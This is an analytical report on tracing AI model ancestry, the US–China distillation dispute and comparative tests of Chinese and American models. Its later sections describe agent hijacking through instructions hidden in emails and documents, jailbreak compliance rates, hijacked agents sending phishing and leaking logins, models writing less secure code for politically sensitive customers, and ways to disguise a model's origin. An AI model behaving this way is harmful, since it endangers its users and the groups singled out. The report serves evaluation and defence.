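Qwen models make up 14.9% of VAIL's catalogue, so 100 models drawn at random would include about 15 of them. For the 27 Nemotron models built on Qwen weights, the closest 100 included an average of 28.1. The ratio is

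28.1% / 14.9% ≈ 1.89

so Qwen models were 1.89 times as common near these Nemotron models as in the whole catalogue. Resampling the 27 models gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.53 to 2.24. Cisco's fingerprints gave a similar ratio of 1.74 for 22 Qwen-based models.

Both methods also put the three groups in the order that NVIDIA's documentation would suggest.

| Starting weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (12.0% expected) | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour (14.9% expected) |
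|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Meta's Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |

Chang and colleagues shuffled the group labels 100,000 times to see how easily chance could produce this order. The reported p-values imply that a pattern at least as strong appeared in one shuffle for VAIL's fingerprints and in none for Cisco's. With either method, Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had no more Qwen neighbours than expected.

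The two methods give different results for the models that began with NVIDIA's own weights. These models have about as many Qwen neighbours as expected when compared by weights, but more than expected when compared by behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to write synthetic training data, which might make a model behave like Qwen without making its weights similar. Chang and colleagues offer a version of this explanation, but they cannot rule out differences between the catalogues and methods, or chance, since the group contains only nine or ten models.

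The averages separate groups much better than they identify individual models. When compared by weights, both the Qwen-based models and the models built on NVIDIA's own weights had between one and five Qwen models among their 15 closest neighbours. A buyer who found three Qwen neighbours for an undocumented Nemotron model could not tell from that count which group it belonged to.

Many of the models are also closely related. Sixteen of the 27 Qwen-based models in VAIL's catalogue come from three Nemotron series, so the 27 provide less evidence than 27 unrelated models would. The confidence intervals do not account for this, or for the choice of catalogue and the number of neighbours to count.

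All four authors work for Cisco or VAIL. The study tests both companies' tools, and both companies stand to gain if buyers want technical checks of a model's origin. The authors are still careful in their claims, stating that similarity does not prove descent because it can also come from shared data, teachers, architectures or training goals. They grouped the models according to NVIDIA's documents and used the fingerprints only to check those groupings. Under the standard they follow, establishing that one model descends from another requires official documentation of the parent and method, verification of the saved weights, or an authoritative outside analysis.

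### Testing a suspected parent

Neither fingerprint works on a service that returns only text. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for that situation. The tester sends the same short random prompts to the model under investigation, g, and a possible parent, f, and compares the first token of each answer. Over T prompts, their similarity is

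μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

where the term in the sum is 1 if both models give the same token for prompt xⱼ, and 0 otherwise. The tester avoids openings such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete in the same way.

Unrelated models also agree on many prompts, so the tester also measures g's similarity to a set of control models. Suppose g agrees with the suspected parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 35%. Chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 100,000. With only 100 prompts, chance could easily produce the same gap. The suspected parent has to be significantly more similar to g than every control model is, and the significance threshold is stricter to account for the number of comparisons.

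Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, they found the parents of 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the parents they named were correct. Using more prompts identified more true descendants but also led to false positives, because the test picked up slight resemblances between unrelated models. When the researchers tested a single suspected parent instead of searching for one, almost all the positive results were correct.

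The choice of control models greatly affected the test's accuracy. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the parents it named in the more varied of two collections were correct. A medical model may resemble another medical model because they do the same work, and general-purpose controls would not reveal this. At least 383 of the 531 models in the more varied collection were derived from others. In a collection of mostly independent models, more of the test's positive results would be false.

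The models had no more than four billion weights, and their makers were not trying to evade the test. A developer who knew about the test could add noise to the answers or train the model further to disguise its origin. The letter-sorting company could use a positive result as a reason to question a supplier, but a negative result would not rule out an undisclosed parent model.

### Composer 2 and Kimi

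A buyer can easily miss a parent model. In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, released its own coding model, Composer 2. The launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining requires a model that someone has already pretrained, but the post did not say whose it was.

Cursor's Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Dataconomy reported that a user had posted an internal model identifier, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". In it, "kimi-k2p5" gives the parent model's name and version, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning. Lee Robinson of Cursor replied that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving Kimi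 out of Cursor's post had been "a miss".

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. According to Cursor's later *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has about 1.04 trillion weights, after comparing how well possible base models predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. Cursor then trained the model further, mostly on code, and used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

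Robinson's figure measures how much computation Cursor added. Cursor's training started from everything Kimi had learned, and its share of the total computation is a poor measure of how much of that survived. An outsider would also have struggled to detect that Kimi was the parent with the methods above. Cursor offered Composer 2 through its own software, so outsiders could not compare its weights with Kimi's. The test by Nikolić and colleagues requires only a model's answers, but heavy further training can prevent it from detecting a parent, and Kimi is more than 200 times as large as any model they tested.

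Cursor has been more open since then. It said that the next version, Composer 2.5, was also built from Kimi K2.5, and announced at the same time that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

### A bill of materials

A bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, would have given buyers this information at the start. Chang and colleagues suggest what one for a model could record:

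- the starting weights, and how the developer changed or merged them
- the major datasets, and the models that generated synthetic text
- the teachers and reward models
- the training services and licences
- everyone who can still access or update the model after release

Composer 2's bill of materials would begin with Kimi K2.5 and include Fireworks AI. Cursor would need a similar list from Moonshot to complete it, since Cursor is unlikely to know every model whose answers were used to train Kimi. If any developer in the chain doesn't provide a list, all the later lists will be incomplete. Later lists would also repeat any false entry, though fingerprints could expose some false claims about weights.

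For the letter-sorting company, the most useful entries may be those that let it act on later news. If someone finds a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, a company with a bill of materials can see at once that Composer 2 needs checking. It would still have to test whether Composer 2 inherited the backdoor.

### The dispute over distillation

Moonshot welcomed Cursor's use of its model, but American developers accuse Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (training on their outputs) without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The White House made a similar accusation in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies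 got better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

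| Company | Period alleged | American models named | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Synthetic training data for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Programming, customer service and other skills in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and programming in M2 |
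| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Programming and agent skills in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT-5.5 | Building its AI models |

The agencies also allege that the companies gained access through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked.

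These details are more specific than the earlier public accusations, but they are mostly conclusions. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but include no sample requests, account records or matching passages of training data. Intelligence agencies often have reasons to withhold such material. American developers could presumably confirm some of the traffic from their own logs, but outside readers have to trust the agencies.

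Release dates give reason to question the agencies' list for DeepSeek. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the 12 American models on the list came out after R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the alleged period had ended. The agencies may be referring to updated versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek released during 2025, but they do not explain this in the entry. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download under a permissive licence.

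The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had already limited that figure to the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments, so it would understate the full cost of developing the model even if DeepSeek had distilled nothing.

### Beijing's reply and counter-claim

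China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). The commerce ministry also described distillation as a normal, neutral technique that companies use around the world.

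The commerce ministry had already claimed in July that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). It was responding to American officials who had accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. CSET's introduction says the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

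Public evidence supports part of the counter-claim. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. NVIDIA's documented use of Qwen for synthetic data is another example. Cursor's Composer 2 inherited Kimi's weights, which is a closer relationship than training on its output, so on this evidence it is not an example. These cases do not show how many American companies do the same, so they do not establish the ministry's claim that "many" do.

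They also do not answer the American complaint, which is about permission. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique. Moonshot and Alibaba publish weights for other companies to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their strongest models and forbid some uses of their models' answers. American companies face complaints about permission too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without consent.

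### What training records would settle

The American developers' logs can show which accounts sent requests, when they sent them and what answers they received. Combined with payment and network records, the logs might also connect those accounts to a company. But they cannot show what the company did with the answers. Its staff might have used them to compare products or write software. The agencies, for example, accuse MiniMax of using Claude Code for its own programming.

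An auditor with both the logs and the Chinese developers' training data could search the data for the logged answers, as infini-gram searches a public corpus. Thousands of long, exact matches would be very hard to explain unless the developer had trained on those answers or on copies of them. If the auditor found none, the developer might still have paraphrased the answers or handed over an incomplete dataset. To rule out an incomplete dataset, the auditor would need a record linking the full dataset to the weights, such as the proof of training data that Choi and colleagues proposed. Their method does not cover reinforcement learning, one of the stages where the agencies allege that Moonshot and MiniMax used American models.

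An auditor would find it harder to detect that a model had been used as a judge. If Claude had only graded answers from the developer's model, the training text might contain no sentences written by Claude. The auditor would have to examine the grades and the program that collected them.

American companies could gather some evidence without the Chinese developers' help. The agencies advise the companies to subtly alter their answers to make them less useful when they suspect distillation. A company could also prepare two equally good wordings of 1,000 answers, send a randomly chosen one from each pair to a suspicious account, and keep the other secret. A model that had never trained on the answers should assign a higher probability to the wording that was sent in about 500 of the pairs. The chance of it doing so in 550 or more is less than one in 1,000. Anyone with the weights of an open-weight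 model could run this test, but it would not show whether the developer had collected the answers itself or acquired them from someone else.

Even complete records would not establish that distillation was the core of a company's strategy. They could show that a billion tokens of Claude's answers went into a model, but not how good the model would have been without them. To find out, the developer would have to train a second version on other data and compare the two.

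## Tests of models from different countries

Anyone who can run a model can test its behaviour, even if its developer publishes nothing about its training. Since early 2025, governments, security companies and researchers have given Chinese and American models the same questions or tasks and compared the results. Such tests can show the letter-sorting company that a particular model gives slanted answers or follows instructions from strangers, but they are much weaker evidence that it does so because its developer is Chinese.

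The best-known tests come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page for the centre lists among its duties assessing "adversaries'" systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The centre therefore has technical expertise, but also an official interest in how American models compare with Chinese ones.

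### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI's first major comparison covered three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, lists 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), 13 of which measured performance.

The security tests included agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can act through software, for instance by reading and sending email. A hijacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of its user's. The letter-sorting company, for example, might receive a letter containing instructions to forward other customers' addresses. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions.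 In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives, according to the security news site iHLS. NIST's summary reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 matched the narratives in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The gap in English was therefore two or three percentage points, on questions chosen for their political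 sensitivity.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion, that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI itself called its results preliminary, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* points out. In his essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Eric Hartford accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and objected that CAISI had presented no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. The objection is a fair reply to Lutnick, but it does not undermine the hijacking results, because a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email puts its user at risk whether or not its developer meant any harm.

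### Kimi K2 Thinking and the language of the question

In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, using a larger set of political questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. It compared Kimi with GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, and DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528. For each question, CAISI had a list of Communist Party talking points. It calculated the average share of these points with which a model's answers agreed:

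S = (1/n) Σ aᵢ/mᵢ

where n is the number of questions, mᵢ is the number of talking points for question i, and aᵢ is the number that the answer supports. An answer that supports one of four points scores 25%. Taken literally, this measure would give a plain refusal a score of zero, although a refusal is the most obvious form of censorship.

Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi scored 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these figures with those in its DeepSeek report because the questions had changed.

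Other testers have not found the same pattern. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. Part of the difference in results may come from which product was tested. A company can add filters to its chatbot that are not in the weights it publishes, and those filters may work in every language.

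Results also depend on which questions are asked. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested the downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it kept close to the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. CAISI called the same model "relatively uncensored" in English. Both findings could be correct, because an average of 7% over many questions can include a few subjects on which the model nearly always follows the official line.

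### Security in CAISI's 2026 reports

CAISI's next three reports on Chinese models contain no political results. CAISI (2026) assessed only the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. With the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), it then tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software. Kimi K2 Thinking's political scores may not apply to K3.

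CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers security in the most detail. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. It hid instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each combination of task and hiding place, it chose the attack that had worked best in a trial run, but GLM-5.2 was never hijacked.

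CAISI then used a program that kept adapting its attacks to the model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. In the misuse tests, it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

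These tests compare the safeguards around the models as well as the models themselves. CAISI used the American models through online services with the developers' safeguards switched on, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without adding any safeguards. This is realistic for the letter-sorting company, which would get no such safeguards with a downloaded model. But all the American models in the security tests were closed, so we can't tell whether differences in the results come from the country or from comparing closed services with downloaded weights. An American open-weight model run on the same servers as the Chinese models would have been a useful comparison.

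The tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 used different attacks, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But GLM-5.2's record against known attacks is good evidence that Chinese models are not inevitably easy to hijack.

### CrowdStrike's political trigger words

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether political words unrelated to a programming task affect the code a model writes. Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 and several other models 50 coding tasks. An instruction before each task named the customer, for example "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 combinations of organisation and place, including one with neither, and repeated each request five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

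The researchers ran R1's published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. Another language model rated the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). That model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when measured against a person's ratings of 85 of the answers.

Without any trigger words, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

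Each combination produced at most 250 answers, from 50 tasks repeated five times. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.038

The gap is then about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time, or three or four times in 120 combinations, so the Tibet result would be weak evidence by itself. CrowdStrike also reports significant increases for mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and chance increases would be unlikely to cluster around subjects that are politically sensitive in China. But CrowdStrike did not publish the result for every combination, so readers can't check how closely the increases follow political sensitivity.

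In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. It wrote a working site, but anyone could open the administrators' page without logging in. The researchers repeated the request, and every site had severe flaws, with 35% protecting passwords badly or not at all. The same request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes R1 wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and then refused. Because the researchers had added no filter, the refusal must come from the weights.

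CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Party's values may have also taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, a side effect like those in the insecure-code experiments. CrowdStrike could not test this because it had no access to DeepSeek's training data. It also sells protection against insecure software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though its explanation is less alarming than sabotage would be.

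### Booz Allen's test of four Chinese models

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, ran a similar study in May 2026 and released it on 5 June. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The main comparison measured how a model's vulnerability score changed when its instructions said the code was for a US federal agency.

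| Model | Developer's country | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | China | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | China | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | −18% |

Booz Allen concludes that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the American government. Qwen's increase is large, but DeepSeek's is so small that it could easily be chance, and Booz Allen gives no margins of error. According to the study's technical appendix, refusals left only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs to score for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, spread over several tasks, 27 trigger phrases and five descriptions of the user.

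Booz Allen's trigger phrases also included a Chinese central government agency and harmless customers such as a local restaurant, but the company published no vulnerability scores for them, which makes the finding harder to interpret. If Qwen's code also became worse for the Chinese agency, the cause might be that Qwen writes longer or more complicated programs for any government. A decline only for the American agency would be much stronger evidence of a bias against the United States.

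Booz Allen published a control for its test of refusals, which used 20 requests for tools that American agencies might want. Eleven involve China and nine involve Russia. Each Russian request has a Chinese counterpart, such as a program to detect hackers from that country. The two unpaired China requests are for an app for whistleblowers and one for the Uyghur diaspora. Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". That can't be literally true, since its chart gives average refusal rates of between 8% and 80% for the Chinese models on tasks related to China, compared with 2% for Claude. The direction of the difference is still informative, because a model that refused military or police work in general would refuse the Russian tasks as well.

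In one example, MiniMax's reasoning referred to a rule against helping with any military system, but the model still wrote the code, with more errors than usual. A developer in any country might adopt such a rule, so this example is weak evidence of anything specific to China.

Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It also advertises its own ability to test foreign models and calls for a ban on untrusted ones in government and critical infrastructure, a policy that would increase demand for its services. Other researchers could check its findings if it released the generated code and the score for every trigger phrase.

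### How much slant survives retraining

The letter-sorting company might hope to remove political slant by training a Chinese model further. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville and colleagues, is the fullest account of how such attempts have turned out. They tested models from ten companies, including original Chinese models and models that developers elsewhere had built from them. The researchers work with the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence operations, paid for the work.

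Colville and colleagues looked for two kinds of slant. They call an answer hard propaganda if it states the official position in official language, often in a few sentences. Soft propaganda looks like an ordinary answer but leaves out or plays down criticism. Qwen2.5, for instance, discussed the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but its answers on China's international reputation were mostly favourable. The newer Qwen3 refused some questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Its English answers defended the Chinese government's actions in Xinjiang, while its Thai and Hindi answers cited criticism from human rights groups. A buyer therefore can't assume that slant is strongest in Chinese.

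The Japanese company Abeja built a model from Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked the model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it eventually replied in Chinese. In one answer, it described itself as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users built on DeepSeek V3, gave a balanced answer to a question about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", NurAI replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

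Colville and colleagues found some Chinese slant in all the retrained models they tested. They think the main reason is that thorough retraining costs too much, so developers train for their own purpose and leave the rest of the model unchanged. That seems plausible, but they didn't measure how much slant retraining removed. They asked doubtful questions three times and judged the answers themselves, without giving each model a score. They also did not report putting the same political questions to American models. Waight and colleagues' results suggest that leading American models would also fail the demanding standard of being "completely free" of slant.

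One of their methods needs particular caution. To reveal a Qwen model's hidden rules, the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning, which said that the model had to remember its training on "what to say about China" and ended with the number 1, as if beginning a list. The model continued with rules such as keeping the answer positive. But a language model continues whatever text it receives, and this text already implied that there were rules about China. Repeating the test with France in place of China, or on an American model, would help to show whether the list reflected Qwen's training.

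Developers can also add a slant of their own. In Malay and Indonesian, NurAI told gay users to reform themselves. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built from the Chinese model Qwen2.5 refused to discuss abuses in Emirati prisons in Yemen. That refusal protects the Emirati government, so Chinese training data would not explain it.

### American models and political criticism

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of eight American models and two from DeepSeek. Researchers asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The others were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The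 researchers sent every request in English from Australia, repeated it five times, and turned off the hosting companies' optional filters.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise the restrictive governments and 14% of requests about the others. Refusal rates varied widely between developers and even between one developer's models. *Fortune* reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five about Xi, and one refusal included the explanation that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China.

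The Oversight Board also asked the models for opinions. The models were less likely to advise users to protest against restrictive governments, and often gave the user's safety as the reason. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable and that its test can't identify the cause, which might be training data, safety training, deliberate restrictions or a combination. Several companies tell users to obey local laws, and a model could have learned to apply that rule to people who live elsewhere.

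American models can therefore protect the Chinese government from criticism even though no Chinese law governs their developers. However, the pattern differs slightly from the one in Booz Allen's test. The American models that refused to criticise Xi often refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia too, which suggests general caution. In that test, the Chinese models were more willing to help against Russia than against China, which suggests something more specific than general caution.

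American chatbots also repeat other governments' messages. Colville and colleagues cite a think tank's finding that four common chatbots included propaganda attributable to the Russian state in a fifth of their answers about Ukraine.

### Separating the country from the developer

A model's test result combines several influences, which a statistician might write as

result = average + country + developer + model + chance

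CAISI's first evaluation included only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, so its results cannot separate the effect of being Chinese from anything unusual about DeepSeek as a company. Asking more questions would not fix this. Booz Allen tested models from four Chinese developers but only one American developer. If its five models were ranked at random, the American model would come first one time in five. To estimate the effect of country, testers would need several developers from each country and models of similar age, size and openness.

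Even a consistent difference between countries could have at least four causes.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The behaviour is present before post-training | Tests of the pretrained model, and retraining on an altered corpus |
| Post-training to satisfy Chinese law | Slant on subjects the law protects, which appears or grows during post-training | The post-training examples, and copies of the model saved before and after |
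| Less safety work | Weakness against attacks of every kind, political or not | Records of safety training, and tests of developers elsewhere who spent as little |
| Deliberate sabotage | Exploitable flaws aimed at particular users | Training examples that pair those users with flawed code, or internal instructions |

The best available evidence suggests that DeepSeek's political slant comes from post-training. DeepSeek built R1-Zero, R1 and R1-0528 from the same pretrained model. Colville and colleagues found almost no political guidance in R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without example answers, but some of the highest levels in R1-0528. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) also presents data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled DeepSeek model up to that time. The original R1 was less predictable.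 For the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025), a researcher got R1 to make the statement in the title without an advanced jailbreak.

The three models had the same pretraining, so their pretraining corpus can't explain why they differ. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and the results support the same conclusion. This model often showed even stronger biases than R1, so training on R1's answers was apparently enough to pass on the behaviour to a model with an American pretraining corpus.

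Chinese law is a likely reason for this post-training, because it requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". To confirm this, an auditor would need DeepSeek's training examples or its instructions to staff. The law alone can't explain the insecure code, because it applies to all four companies in Booz Allen's test, yet the increases in their models' scores ranged from 0% to 130%.

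Weak safety work is a better explanation for the hijacking results. A model that follows hidden instructions in an email will follow them from any attacker, including one hostile to China. GLM-5.2's performance suggests that a Chinese developer can fix this weakness while under the same law.

None of these tests provides good evidence of sabotage. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 wrote invalid code for a Tibetan financial institution, whereas a saboteur would presumably want the program to run. But a saboteur might choose rare triggers that no tester has tried, so finding no sabotage in tens of thousands of trials does not rule it out.

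The letter-sorting company can protect itself against some of these faults without knowing their cause. It could put hidden instructions in sample letters, ask its own sensitive questions in every language it uses, and compare several models from each country. It should test the exact copy it plans to install, because Colville and colleagues cite cases where compressing a retrained Chinese model brought its censorship back. It should repeat the tests with each new release, since DeepSeek greatly changed R1's political answers between January and May 2025 without changing its name or pretraining.

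## How developers and governments treat a model's country of origin

Some companies rule out Chinese models without testing them. Nathan Lambert, who works on the fully open OLMo models, wrote in May 2025 that far more companies than most people realise cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because of where they come from (*What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, in the newsletter Interconnects). Some refuse even to run the weights on their own servers, although their staff know that weights alone cannot send anything back to the developer.

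These companies mainly worry that Chinese values in the models' output might influence their business indirectly, or that the models might write code with security holes. The second worry is more pressing when a model also runs code on the company's systems. Lambert thought the models of the time were very likely safe, but noted that many people expected the danger to grow as AI became more important in international politics. An IT department that can't remove a risk and expects it to grow has some reason to avoid these models.

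Lambert concluded that Chinese developers could never fully reassure Western companies without releasing their training data. The developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on the article, called the closed training data "the root problem", because nobody can rule out that an open-weight model would add backdoors to the code it writes.

Lambert believes these refusals are common but described the evidence as hearsay, since companies seldom announce what they have decided not to use. Lambert also acknowledged a bias, because OLMo could gain the customers that Chinese models lose. Closed data can't fully explain the refusals, because Meta and Google also withhold the training data for Llama and Gemma, the main Western alternatives that Lambert names, and Lambert expects IT departments to object to those models because of their licences. The companies presumably think a Chinese developer is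 more likely than an American one to tamper with a model, or be pressured to, and closed data prevents them from checking. Publishing the data would only partly solve this, since a developer could still train on undisclosed text or write a backdoor directly into the weights.

### How far testing can replace trust

Lambert quotes a social media user who compared avoiding Chinese models to not using a pen because it was made in China, and admits to once thinking much the same. A company can disconnect a downloaded model from the internet, test it and keep using the version it tested, so the developer's nationality seems a poor substitute for examining the model.

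Test results give this view some support. DeepSeek and Z.ai are both Chinese developers, but CAISI found DeepSeek's models easy to hijack and could not hijack Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with publicly known attacks. Lambert also discusses SpeechMap.ai, a project that tests which political requests models refuse. The Chinese models avoided many questions about China but were often more willing than American ones to write about American politics. Microsoft's modified version of a DeepSeek model refused more often than any other version built on DeepSeek V3. A buyer who looked only at a model's country would also miss the effect of the hosting service. SpeechMap found that a moderation layer on Microsoft's Azure cloud service blocked nearly 60% of the project's prompts before they reached the model.

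How much a clean test should reassure a buyer depends on what the test can find. Let p be the buyer's estimate, before testing, of the chance that a model has a backdoor, and d the chance that the tests would find one if it were there. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose a buyer puts p at 2% for a Chinese model and 0.2% for an American one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

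| Chance that the tests find a backdoor | Remaining risk, Chinese model | Remaining risk, American model |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
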